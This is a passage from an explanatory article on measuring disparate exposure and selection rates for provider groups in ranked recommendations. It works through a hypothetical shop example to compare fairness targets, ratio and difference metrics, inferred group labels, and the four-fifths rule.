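# Measuring disparate exposure in ranked recommendations

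## What exposure and selection rate mean in a recommender

A recommender system is software that picks the few items from a large collection that a user is most likely to want. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest songs and films, social networks to fill a feed, and employment sites to match people with vacancies. Rampisela (2025) explains in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that a recommender usually predicts how relevant each item is to the user, meaning how well it suits their needs or tastes, then sorts the items by predicted relevance and shows the top of the list.

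Because the collection is long and the list is short, most users never see most items. Disparate exposure means that the platform shows one group's items less often, or lower in the list, than another's. A group is any set of items or providers that share an attribute, such as the author's gender or the seller's region. A provider is the person or firm behind an item, such as a seller, a musician or a job applicant whose profile a recruiter might see. The tools for measuring disparate exposure come from fair machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies whether automated decisions treat people and groups fairly.

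Fairness to providers is separate from fairness to users. A job site that keeps sending irrelevant vacancies to one group of job-seekers treats those users badly, even if every employer on the site gets plenty of attention. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the providers' side, in which artists and record labels want visibility, while a music platform may want engagement and so promote mostly the artists who are already popular. The two kinds of fairness can conflict. Rampisela notes that if a service promoted niche films to a general audience, those films would gain exposure but the viewers would be less satisfied.

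A member of a professional network both views lists of suggested contacts and appears on other members' lists. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these two roles and observes that such systems generally optimise for the viewer. Exposure and selection rate describe what happens to the members on the list.

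### Two stages and a few places

The most accurate ranking models are too slow to run on a whole collection. According to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the advertising system of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, industrial recommenders typically have a few hundred milliseconds to search billions of items. They therefore work in two stages. A fast first stage cuts the collection to a candidate set of around a thousand items, and a slower model scores and orders only those. *OneShot* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Instagram's short-video recommendations, describes the same process, narrowing billions of items to a few thousand candidates and then to the dozens that the user gets.

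The first stage is usually fast because it turns each user and each item into a list of numbers separately, then compares the two lists with a simple multiplication. The ranking model has time to examine the user and item together. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) calls the first-stage programs "nominators", a fitting name because an item that none of them puts forward can't be recommended.

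An item can drop out at either stage, and nobody can tell which from a count of what users saw. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of a shop whose first stage misjudges the relevance of small businesses' items, so disproportionately few of them reach the ranking model. Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Random Isn't Always Fair* that a platform can only shuffle the candidates it has, so a random order, which many researchers regard as the most equal one available, can preserve an imbalance from the first stage. If a candidate set holds 18 items from one group and 2 from another, a random order gives the second group a tenth of the places on average, whatever its share of the full collection.

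An item that drops out at the second stage may still suit the user. In Taobao's video feed, the ranking model scores hundreds of candidates for each request, and many high-scoring videos never reach the screen because there are too few positions. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) saved these unseen videos for 30 days and put the ones from categories new to the user back into the candidate set. In an experiment on live traffic, users watched 2.62% more videos to the end, and total views did not fall.

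Users click more on items in higher positions, even when lower items are equally relevant, a tendency known as position bias. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fair ranking* that a small difference in estimated relevance can therefore become a large difference in attention.

The list length, written k, is the number of recommendations one user sees in one list. Rampisela gives 1 to 20 as a typical range in evaluations and attributes it to the limited size of the interface. Much everyday use is near the bottom of that range. A phone screen fits a few products before the user has to scroll, and a "people you may know" box may have room for only a handful of people. A chatbot asked for a hotel or a plumber will often name only two or three.

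### What a lost place costs

On Amazon's German marketplace, the list that matters most for sales has only one position. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon highlights one offer in a field called the Buy Box. The trade publication PPC Land reports that this field generates the vast majority of transactions on the site, while offers listed under "Other sellers on Amazon" get a small fraction. When Amazon's algorithms flagged an offer's price as above a cap, Amazon kept the offer out of the Buy Box and restricted its display in search results.

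Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), objected in a preliminary assessment that the caps were opaque and often set below what sellers needed to break even, which could drive some of them off the marketplace. On 5 February 2026 it prohibited the mechanisms and ordered Amazon to surrender the economic benefits, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Cartel Office prohibited Amazon from applying price control mechanisms*. Amazon said it would appeal, Retail Insight Network reports. The case is evidence of the value of visibility but not of discrimination against a social group, because the sellers shared high prices, not a region or gender. When one seller loses the box, a rival's offer can take it, and Amazon is one of those rivals.

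In November 2025, women on LinkedIn changed the names or gender settings on their profiles to see whether their posts would reach more people. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) describes inconsistent results. One woman reported 818% more impressions under a man's name and another reported a 220% rise in reach, but a third, whose profile now registered her as a Black man, lost visibility. LinkedIn replied that its feed does not use demographic information as a signal and that side-by-side snapshots are not a reliable measure.

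LinkedIn is right about the snapshots, because one account over one day cannot separate the effect of gender from the effect of the post, the day or other people's curiosity about the experiment. Its other answer is less conclusive, because the feed uses signals such as a member's job and network, and Hinchliffe observes that men may have an advantage in these to begin with. A platform can give women less exposure without using gender as a signal, and finding out whether it does requires counts over many members and many lists.

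### One example, counted through

Suppose a shop has 100 items, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. It has 1,000 users, each of whom sees one list of 3 items, and any item could appear in any list. A placement is one appearance of one item in one user's list, so there are 3,000 placements. Group B gets 450 of them, most in the lowest position.

| Position | Placements of A | Placements of B | B's share |
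|---|---|---|---|
| First | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Second | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Third | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| All positions | 2,550 | 450 | 15% |

The 15% in the bottom row is B's placement share, the fraction of all placements that B holds. B supplies 20% of the items.

Selection rate, a measure that comes from yes-or-no decisions, expresses the same count in another form. An employer screening applicants for interviews makes one decision about each person, and a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get an interview. If 24 of 80 applicants from one group and 6 of 20 from another get an interview, both rates are 30%. American employment guidelines compare such rates using the four-fifths rule. In machine learning, as Deldjoo and colleagues explain, statistical parity requires a yes-or-no classifier to give positive predictions to different groups at the same rate, whatever the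 true outcomes.

A recommender decides about every item afresh for every list. Each of B's 20 items could have appeared in all 1,000 lists, which makes 20,000 chances, and B's items took 450 of them. The definition becomes:

selection rate = the group's placements ÷ (the group's items × the number of lists)

For B this gives 450 ÷ 20,000, or 2.25%. For A it gives 2,550 ÷ 80,000, or about 3.19%. The average item from B appeared in 22.5 lists, and the average item from A appeared in about 32.

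Both rates are tiny, and no change of policy would raise them much overall, because the shop has only three places per list however good its items are. The rate over all 100 items stays at exactly 3%, so A loses a placement whenever B gains one. Because A has four times as many items, raising B's rate by one percentage point lowers A's by a quarter of a point. An employer, by contrast, could interview everyone who clears the bar. An employer with a single vacancy has the same constraint as the shop, but the yes-or-no formula doesn't include it, which lets both groups' rates rise together. Patro and colleagues hold that fairness notions from classification carry over to rankings only "to a certain extent", since a ranking compares items with one another.

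Selection rate also counts a first place and a third place equally. Exposure instead weights each placement by the chance that a user looks at its position. If those chances are w₁, w₂ and w₃, then B's exposure is 50w₁ + 100w₂ + 300w₃, out of a total of 1,000 × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃). In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) define an item's exposure as a weighted sum of this kind and note that, with equal weights, it is the number of users whose lists contain the item. With equal weights, B has 15% of the exposure, the same as its placement share. If users looked only at the first item, B would have 5%. If attention never increases down the list, B's true share is between 5% and 15%, and its exact value depends on the attention model that supplies the weights.

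Exposure is a proxy for what providers want, which is usually a sale or a job. Patro and colleagues give the example of employers who discriminate among the candidates they see. Distributing exposure more evenly may then change outcomes very little.

### Equal rates or rates in line with relevance

Judging whether B's treatment is fair requires a standard as well as these quantities, and two standards dominate the literature on group fairness.

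For rankings, statistical parity requires the platform to show groups at equal rates, whatever their relevance. Akpinar and colleagues express this as a requirement that the average exposure per member be the same for every group. In the shop, with all positions counted equally, parity would give each group an average of 30 placements per item, and B would get 600 in total.

Under the other standard, exposure should be in line with relevance, so items that suit users better should appear more often or higher up. Rampisela gives the example of a film service that recommends blockbusters more often than niche films because more people enjoy them. By the same reasoning, a recruitment site that ranks two similarly qualified applicants far apart is unfair to the lower-ranked one.

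The same 450 placements can be too few under one standard and enough under the other. Under parity, B is 150 short. Under the relevance standard, again with all positions counted equally, B has exactly its due if its items account for 15% of the total relevance in the shop, but is 300 short if they account for 25%.

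## Choosing the groups, the eligible items and the target share

Under statistical parity, group B in the shop is 150 placements short. That figure depends on decisions about which items belong to B, which items the shop could have shown, and what share B should have had. Other decisions can produce a wider gap, no gap, or a gap in B's favour from the same 3,000 placements.

### Drawing the groups

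Using two groups simplifies the arithmetic, and many older fairness metrics handle only two. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) point out that such metrics are no use to an auditor who cares about combinations of race and gender. The paper instead uses subgroups defined by two or more attributes. A ranking that treats every subgroup equally also treats the broader groups equally, but the reverse is not always true. Suppose a site has 40 sellers, ten in each combination of gender and region. Each northern woman and southern man appears 40 times, and each northern man and southern woman appears 20 times. Women average 30 appearances, and so do men, northerners and southerners. An auditor who checks gender and region separately would find no disparity, although half the sellers appear twice as often as the other half.

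Splitting B's 20 items by gender and three age bands leaves about three items in each subgroup, so one popular item determines the subgroup's rate. A minimum group size avoids this but can hide differences between smaller or overlapping groups. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026), a replication of a method for fairer recommendations, notes this problem in the original protocol, which computed fairness only for groups of at least 30. Applying the same threshold to the shop's items would exclude all of B.

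A good result on one attribute is weak evidence of a good result on the others. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) used eight attributes to score the fairness of programs that reorder search results. Language, gender and age typically scored fairest. Geographic location scored worse, probably because the programs read only the text of each document, which often leaves location out.

Some items have several providers. Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2020), in *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems*, split such items between groups when calculating each group's share of the catalogue, so a film by one woman and two men counts as a third of a film for women. When they studied online courses, they dropped those offered by companies, because a company has no gender, so their results describe only part of the catalogue.

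### Missing and inferred labels

Platforms often don't know who belongs to which group, because the law may restrict the collection of such data and many people prefer not to disclose it. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) describes a common compromise on hiring sites, where some users volunteer their details and the developers extrapolate to the rest. However, the volunteers may differ from the other users. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that in some settings the chance that a person's group label is missing depends on the group.

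The alternative is to infer labels, usually from names. Boratto and colleagues sent course teachers' full names to a commercial service and kept only the predictions made with more than 75% confidence. Ghosh and colleagues checked the labels from five inference programs against known labels and found that the programs tended to label members of minorities as White. A program that worked from photographs also tended to label women as men.

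Even random labelling errors shrink a measured gap, as the shop shows. Suppose B consists of sellers from one region, and a program mislabels 6 of B's 20 items as A and 4 of A's 80 items as B. The apparent group B now has 18 items, 14 of them real. If the mislabelled items are typical of their groups, the 14 real ones bring 315 placements and the 4 strays bring about 128, for an apparent placement share of 14.75%. B really has 20% of the catalogue and 15% of the placements, a gap of 5 points. The auditor sees 18% and 14.75%, a gap of only 3.25 points. In general:

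measured gap = true gap × (1 − p − w)

Here p is the fraction of A's items labelled B (5%) and w is the fraction of B's items labelled A (30%), so the auditor sees 65% of the true gap.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, measured the errors of BISG, a widely used method that estimates race from surname and location. They applied it to 100,000 registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records race, and assigned a label when the estimated probability passed 50%. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled White, 14% were Black.

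In a simulated audit, a platform delivered two adverts to the same audience of 10,000, and the auditor compared the share of Black people among the roughly 650 who saw each one. Using inferred race labels, the auditor found no significant skew even when the platform delivered one advert to Black users at about 74% to 92% of the neutral rate and to White users at a correspondingly higher rate. The same test detected the skew when it used true labels or corrected the inferred counts for the known error rates. Raising the threshold to 70% cut the 47% error to 38% but shrank the test audience by excluding people whose names are weak evidence of race.

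Imana and colleagues prove that, in their model, inferred labels understate a real skew and never create a false one. The model assumes that the platform's algorithm responds to people's true race and that mislabelled people otherwise behave like the rest of their group, but either assumption can fail. If the six B items mislabelled as A are also B's best sellers, perhaps because buyers prefer local-sounding names, the group labelled B loses far more than a proportional share of its placements and the measured gap grows. Imana and colleagues also cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes understated disparities and sometimes overstated them.

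Dividing the measured gap by (1 − p − w) recovers the true gap only under such assumptions. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) prove in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* that inferred labels can't be used to assess fairness without assumptions about the errors. Jaenich and colleagues tried this correction on searches of Wikipedia articles with known labels. When they compared articles about Africa with all others, the correction raised the average error in the unfairness score from 0.013 to 0.020. It made no difference for gender and slightly increased the error for the age of the topic.

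Their own method also runs each search on a separate pool of labelled articles and uses the results to estimate how the classifier errs on the kind of article that search returns. It had the smallest error in every comparison. With two groups, its advantage over simple counting was not statistically significant, but with several gender categories it cut the average error from 0.068 to 0.037.

The shortest ranking in these tests had 50 articles, and most of the methods did worse on shorter rankings than on longer ones. In a list of three, one wrong label changes a group's share by 33 percentage points. Pooling many lists helps less than it seems to, because the shop's 3,000 placements contain at most 100 different items. A mislabeled item is mislabeled in every list where it appears, so adding users doesn't average out the error.

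A more cautious approach is to report a range. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this for medical software by repeating the assessment under several assumed levels of labelling error. In the shop, suppose the auditor is sure that 5% of A's items are mislabelled but knows only that the figure for B is between 10% and 40%. The measured gap of 3.25 points then corresponds to a true gap between 3.8 and 5.9 points.

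### What could the platform have shown?

The denominator of a selection rate depends on the eligible pool, the items the platform could have shown. The broadest pool is the whole catalogue, minus anything out of stock. Many recommenders also exclude items the user has already bought or watched, so the pool differs from user to user. A loyal customer of B's sellers, for example, has fewer B items in their pool.

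The candidate set is a narrower pool. Suppose the shop's first stage passes each A item to the ranking model in 40% of lists and each B item in 20%. An average candidate set then holds 32 items from A and 4 from B. For these candidates, the table compares a neutral ranking stage, which gives every candidate the same chance of a place, with one that produces the shop's actual counts.

| | Group A | Group B |
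|---|---|---|
| Neutral ranking: placements | 2,667 | 333 |
| Rate over the catalogue | 3.33% | 1.67% |
| Rate over the candidates | 8.33% | 8.33% |
| Actual ranking: placements | 2,550 | 450 |
| Rate over the catalogue | 3.19% | 2.25% |
| Rate over the candidates | 7.97% | 11.25% |

Under the neutral ranking, a B item reaches users half as often as an A item, but an auditor who starts from the candidates finds no gap. Using the actual counts, that auditor would conclude that the shop favours B by about 40%.

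Both sets of rates are correct. The catalogue rate is the candidate rate multiplied by the chance of becoming a candidate, so B's catalogue rate is 11.25% × 20% = 2.25%. An engineer working on the ranking model needs the candidate rate, but a seller needs the catalogue rate because it measures how often customers see the product, regardless of which program dropped it. A platform that publishes only the candidate rate leaves out the stage that removes most of the catalogue.

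The shop's ranking model could still raise B's count, because each list has three places and, on average, four B candidates to fill them. But reordering cannot recover relevant items that the first stage missed, as *Reproducing FACTER* points out.

The third possible pool contains only the items that suit each user. Using it addresses the objection that nobody is owed exposure to users who don't want their product. But it requires relevance estimates, which may carry the bias the audit is meant to detect.

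### When a random order is less equal than a ranking

Bower and colleagues at Twitter report that shuffling the candidates can make exposure less equal than ranking them by relevance. Their example has ten consumers and ten producers, lettered A to J (unrelated to the shop's groups). Each consumer has four candidates and looks only at the first. Consumer 1's candidates, in order of relevance, are A, B, C and J. Consumer 2's are B, C, D and J, and the pattern moves along one letter at a time, so each producer is the best match for exactly one consumer. J is also a candidate for the other nine consumers, usually in last place.

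When the candidate sets are ranked by relevance, every producer gets one view. When the order is random, each candidate has a one-in-four chance of coming first. J is in all ten sets, so it gets 2.5 views on average. A, B and C are in four sets each and still average one view, while D to I are in three each and average 0.75. Ranking by relevance hid J's advantage of being in every set, because J was rarely anyone's best match.

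A set-up like this can arise when the first stage finds too few candidates and fills the gaps with popular accounts. Bower and colleagues say they have met the problem in practice, but their figures come from simulations. In the main one, 2,000 users each received a set of 40 candidates out of 1,000 and viewed the first 10. Ten low-relevance candidates were far more likely than the rest to enter the sets. They measured the share of all views that went to the most-viewed 1% of candidates, which would be 1% if views were spread equally. With random ordering, that share was more than 20%, close to the maximum of 25% that ten candidates would get if they appeared in every set.

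Their remedy takes into account how often each item becomes a candidate. The system draws each list one place at a time, and an item's chance of coming next is proportional to a weight:

weight = α × exp(β × relevance) + 1 ÷ (W + α)

W is the number of candidate sets that contain the item, and α and β are settings that the platform chooses. The first term dominates when α is large, so the order follows relevance, but as α approaches zero the second term dominates and rarely nominated items move up. In the simulation this reduced the top 1%'s share to 2%, while an existing method that randomises by relevance alone got no lower than 6%.

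A second test used records of loan applicants, with 200 candidates and sets of 15, of which only 5 were viewed. The new method got below 3%, while the others could not get below 12%. In both tests, though, the over-nominated candidates had low relevance by design, and correcting for frequency harms users least in that case. The results show that the problem can be large, but not how common it is.

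Bower and colleagues list several limits. A platform must estimate W from past traffic, and the estimate may depend on the period chosen. Nobody knows whether this formula is the best one, and a new relevance model would require new settings. Ranking may also be unable to correct for very uneven candidate sets. A producer who appears in only one candidate set can get at most one view, however the items are ranked. If a user sees three items and has four candidates that no other user has, one of the four gets no views.

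They also offer a group version, in which W is the number of times any member of the item's group was a candidate. In the shop, A's items were candidates 32,000 times and B's 4,000 times, so with α near zero a B item weighs eight times as much as an A item. In a set of 32 A items and 4 B items, the two groups then have equal total weight, and B takes first place half the time. The original version counts each item separately. A typical A item was in 400 sets and a typical B item in 200, so a B item weighs twice as much as an A item. In the same set, B then takes first place 20% of the time, which matches its share of the catalogue. Counting by group instead of by item therefore raises B's target share from 20% to 50%.

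### What share should the group have?

*Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation* (Marras, Boratto and colleagues, 2022) sets out several targets and applies them to the same film ratings. Women directed 10% of the films in the catalogue, and those films drew 7% of the users' interactions. A standard recommender gave these films 6% of the exposure in lists of ten. That is 1 percentage point below a target based on interactions, 4 below one based on the catalogue, and 44 below an equal split between women and men.

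The shop's counts vary just as widely. In the table, B's items are assumed to make up 12% of past purchases and 25% of the items that suit users.

| Target | B's target share | Target placements | B's actual 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 1,500 | 1,050 short |
| Relevant items | 25% | 750 | 300 short |
| Catalogue | 20% | 600 | 150 short |
| Past purchases | 12% | 360 | 90 over |
| Candidates | 11.1% | 333 | 117 over |

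Equal shares assume that each group is entitled to the same total exposure, whatever its size. A's sellers would object, because the average B item would appear 75 times and the average A item about 19 times. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) acknowledges that fairness between groups can mean treating similarly qualified individuals differently. The target also depends on how the auditor defines the groups, since splitting A in two would cut B's share from a half to a third. Marras and colleagues call equal shares "parity", but statistical parity, which requires equal rates per item, leads to the catalogue share.

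Marras and colleagues also measured how each target affected the quality of users' recommendations. They reordered the recommendations to approach each target and scored the results with NDCG, which is higher when relevant items are near the top of the list. The interaction target left the score at 0.13, the catalogue target lowered it to 0.12, and the equal split lowered it to 0.11. The equal split raised the women's exposure to 47% but reduced the variety of films recommended across all users, because the program kept reusing the same few films by women.

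A target based on catalogue share assumes that every listed item has an equal claim to be shown. Users may object that some items are better than others, and *hyperFA*IR* gives the example of a ranking by height, where a difference between men and women is justified. Providers may object that they were unfairly kept out of the catalogue. Boratto and colleagues state that their catalogue target assumes unbiased curation, and mention a job site that refuses to list female engineers. Such a site could still meet its catalogue target. A seller could also raise a group's target by listing the same product several times.

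A target based on past interactions uses users' earlier choices as evidence of what they want, but users could choose only from what the platform showed them. A group with little exposure therefore gets few clicks, which lowers its target. In another set of film ratings, Boratto and colleagues found that women directors had 6.0% of the catalogue, 3.9% of the interactions and 2.8% of the exposure. Their exposure was thus 3.2 percentage points below a target based on the catalogue, but only 1.1 points below one based on interactions. Marras and colleagues also include a personal target, set for each user as the group's share of that user's own history. This suits users who do prefer one group's work, but it gives a new group almost no chance of gaining exposure.

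Setting each group's target to its share of the relevant items avoids rewarding a long catalogue or past popularity. Jaenich and colleagues do this, counting all the articles that assessors had judged relevant to a search. Providers would object if the assessors undervalued their work, and most shops have no assessors, only a model's predictions of relevance.

With three places per list, no single list can meet most of these targets. B can hold none, a third, two thirds or all of the places, but not 20%. The LinkedIn algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues tested guarantees each group its target share of the first k places, rounded down. B's share of three places is 0.6, which rounds down to zero. The shop could therefore leave B out of every list of three and still satisfy the rule, which requires a B item only once a list has five places.

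## Selection rates when few items are shown

One list of three says little about how the shop treats group B, so auditors usually pool the placements from many lists and compare the groups' selection rates. B's rate is 2.25% and A's is 3.19%. An auditor can subtract one rate from the other or divide:

difference = A's rate − B's rate = 0.94 percentage points

ratio = B's rate ÷ A's rate = 0.71

For these 3,000 placements, the gap in selection rates is less than one percentage point, which sounds negligible. But the ratio is 0.71, meaning that the average B item appears 29% less often than the average A item, and that sounds serious.

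### The largest gap a short list allows

If the shop stopped showing B altogether, A would take all 3,000 placements out of its 80,000 chances, so its rate would rise to 3.75% and B's would fall to zero. The gap would be only 3.75 percentage points, and an auditor who tolerated gaps of up to 5 points would pass the shop despite B's total exclusion.

The limit comes from the number of places. If group A has n_A items with selection rate r_A, and group B has n_B items with selection rate r_B, then an average list holds n_A × r_A items from A and n_B × r_B from B. Together they fill the k places:

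n_A × r_A + n_B × r_B = k

A's rate is highest when B's is zero, which gives:

largest possible difference = k ÷ n_A

This limit assumes that any item can appear in any list and that A has enough items to fill one. It shrinks as the catalogue grows. A shop with 10,000 items, the same 80:20 split and three places per list could exclude B completely and still have a gap of less than 0.04 percentage points.

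A gap in B's favour can reach 15 points, because B's rate would be 3,000 ÷ 20,000, or 15%, if the shop showed only B. A one-point gap is therefore a fifteenth of the largest possible gap against A, but more than a quarter of the largest possible gap against B.

An obvious repair is to divide the difference by its largest possible value. In the shop, 0.94 ÷ 3.75 is 25%. Substituting the equation for k into the difference shows what this percentage means:

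rescaled difference = 1 − (B's placement share ÷ B's catalogue share)

B has 20% of the catalogue but 15% of the placements, so it is missing 25% of the placements that parity would give it (1 − 15 ÷ 20), or 150 out of 600. Rescaling matters most when an auditor compares lists of different lengths. The next table uses the shop's own counts as if users saw only the top item, then the top two, then all three.

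| Places counted | B's rate | A's rate | Difference (points) | Largest possible | Rescaled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 1.19% | 0.94 | 1.25 | 75% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.75% | 2.31% | 1.56 | 2.50 | 62.5% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2.25% | 3.19% | 0.94 | 3.75 | 25% | 0.71 |

With one place, B gets 50 placements, a quarter of the 200 that parity would give it. With three places, it gets 450, three quarters of the 600 that parity would give it. The plain difference is the same in both cases, so someone who saw only that figure would miss the change.

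The limits are still lopsided after rescaling. If the shop showed only B, the rescaled difference would be −400%, compared with 100% if it showed only A. An auditor can divide by k ÷ n_B instead whenever the gap favours B, which makes the limits 100% and −100%, but the same percentage then represents a different number of placements on each side of zero. Rescaling also does not make a short list more informative. The rescaled difference for a single list can only be 100%, −67%, −233% or −400%, for none, one, two or three B items. If some shoppers search for products that only B sells, the shop cannot exclude B from their lists, so k ÷ n_A overstates the largest possible gap in A's favour.

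Some researchers subtract shares instead of using selection rates. Boratto and colleagues take the absolute difference between a group's share of the catalogue and its share of the placements or exposure in lists of ten. List length cancels out, but the group's size limits the possible shortfall, because a group with 6% of the catalogue can fall at most 6 points short. In their film data, women directors' exposure was 3.2 points short, or 53% of that maximum. The women's exposure rose to 5.2% when the researchers added training data involving women's films, and to 5.8% when they also adjusted the training to correct the women's share of predicted relevance. The shortfall thus fell from 53% of the maximum to 13% and then 3%, which shows the improvement more clearly than a fall from 3.2 points to 0.2. However, because the measure uses the absolute difference, an overshoot of 0.2 points would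 give the same score as a shortfall of 0.2 points.

### What the ratio keeps and what it hides

The list length cancels out of the ratio. Dividing one selection rate by the other is the same as dividing B's placements by A's, then dividing the result by B's items over A's:

ratio = (450 ÷ 2,550) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 0.71

If the shop showed 20 items per list and B still held 15% of the placements, the rates would be 15% and 21.25%. The difference would grow to 6.25 points, but the ratio would stay at 0.71.

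The ratio of selection rates, unlike the difference, is also the product of the ratios at a recommender's two stages. In the earlier example, B's items became candidates half as often as A's, and the ranking model then chose B's candidates 1.41 times as often as A's. Multiplying 0.5 by 1.41 gives the overall ratio of 0.71, which shows that the first stage caused the disparity and the second partly offset it.

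The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The average B item is absent from 97.75% of lists and the average A item from 96.81%, a ratio of 1.01. A platform could truthfully say that it leaves out B's items only 1% more often than A's. Even if it never showed B's items, the ratio would be 100 ÷ 96.25, or 1.04.

Hiring audits have the same ambiguity in a milder form. An employer who accepts 50% of one group and 40% of another has an acceptance ratio of 0.8 and a rejection ratio of 1.2, and either figure reveals the gap. A recommender leaves out any given item most of the time, so the ratio of absence rates is always close to 1. The ratio of appearance rates is the useful one here because providers compete to appear. The difference between the two groups' rates in the recommender avoids the problem because it is 0.94 percentage points whichever outcome the auditor counts.

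In *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation*, Verma, Gao and Shah describe skew@k, the logarithm of a group's share of the top k places divided by its desired share. With the catalogue share as the target, B's skew is the natural logarithm of 15 ÷ 20, or −0.29. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.75 rather than 0.71 because it compares B with the average item in the shop, including B's own, instead of with A. The logarithm treats under- and over-representation symmetrically, so a group with half its target share scores −0.69 and a group with double scores +0.69.

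Auditors need to check a paper's definitions before its numbers. Verma and colleagues first define statistical parity as equal numbers of items from each group in the top k, which would mean 1,500 placements for each group in the shop. An auditor who compared raw counts would get a ratio of 450 ÷ 2,550, or 0.18, while the ratio of rates from the same data is 0.71.

### Zero counts

Ratios fail when a group has no placements. If B has none, the ratio is zero, whether B was left out of one list by chance or was absent from a million. Skew@k is then undefined because it takes the logarithm of zero. If A has none, the ratio of rates is undefined because its denominator is zero.

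These cases are rare in large catalogues with long lists, but common when a list has only one to three places. A random choice of three items from the shop would contain nothing from B about 51% of the time. When a list has only one place, its ratio is always either zero or undefined.

Software often skips undefined values, which biases an average over lists because the skipped lists are exactly the ones in which B took every place. Another common remedy is to add a small constant, such as half a placement, to each group's count. For one list containing three A items, this raises B's ratio from zero to 0.57, a value that reflects the constant more than the shop's behavior. Over 1,000 lists without B, the same adjustment gives a ratio below 0.001, so the distortion is negligible, but with that many lists an auditor also has less need of the constant.

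Pooling the counts before dividing removes most zeros. If a zero remains after pooling many lists, it is probably the most important finding in the audit, and the auditor should report it as a count, such as "no placements out of 3,000". With few lists, the ratio can also vary widely by chance, even when neither count is zero.

### Shown at least once

Another way to escape tiny selection rates is to ask what fraction of each group's items appeared at least once during the audit. Every item then gets a single yes or no, as in hiring, and the percentages look familiar. But they depend on how long the auditor keeps counting. If an item has the same chance r of appearing in each list, independently of the others, its chance of appearing at least once in N lists is:

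1 − (1 − r)^N

Applying this to the shop's two selection rates gives:

| Lists counted | B shown at least once | A shown at least once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 20% | 28% | 0.74 |
| 50 | 68% | 80% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 90% | 96% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The shop behaves the same way in every row. After 1,000 lists, both groups reach 100% and the measure shows no disparity, although B's items still appear 29% less often. A platform could therefore get a better result just by lengthening the audit.

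Real recommenders favour some items within each group, so saturation takes longer. If two of B's 20 items took all 450 of B's placements, only 10% of B's items would have appeared, whatever the percentage-point gap between the selection rates. The measure would then show how many providers are shut out entirely, which selection rates miss. However, it counts an item that appears once the same as one that appears regularly. If each of B's items appeared exactly once in 1,000 lists, B would score 100% with 20 placements out of 3,000.

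Selection can also be measured by how many users saw at least one item from B. Based on the position counts, this number is between 300 and 450. It is 300 if every list with B in first or second place also had B in third, and 450 if no list had more than one B item. Choosing items at random would show a B item to about 492 of the 1,000 users. This measure is informative for lists of three, but it saturates as lists get longer. With 20 places, a random choice would show a B item to about 99% of users.

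### The four-fifths rule

An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.71 still has to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter. Many auditors use a threshold from American employment practice, where a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal bodies adopted the Guidelines in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination (Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). To apply the rule, an employer finds the race, sex or ethnic group with the highest selection rate and takes four-fifths of that rate. If it hired 40% of the applicants from that group, the threshold is 32%. Enforcement agencies generally regard a lower rate for any other group as evidence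 of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages that group. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small.

An employer can fail the test and still win in court. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, sets out three steps for a claim of disparate impact, which needs no proof of intent. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

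New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of them, by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest rate of any category. The city sets no minimum ratio, but readers who know the federal rule are likely to compare the results with 0.8.

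When a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the city replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. This measure can completely miss a disparity in a ranked list. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants, and 40 of 80 men and 10 of 20 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the highest-scoring woman ranks twentieth and the recruiter reads only the top three profiles, none of those profiles belongs to a woman.

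### Should the rule apply to ranked lists?

In the shop, B's selection rate is 0.71 times A's, so B fails the four-fifths test. B would pass with 500 placements, which would make the rates 2.5% for B and 3.125% for A. Because the test uses selection rates, which ignore position, the shop could reach 500 by replacing an A item with a B item in the third position of 50 lists, without giving B any more first or second places.

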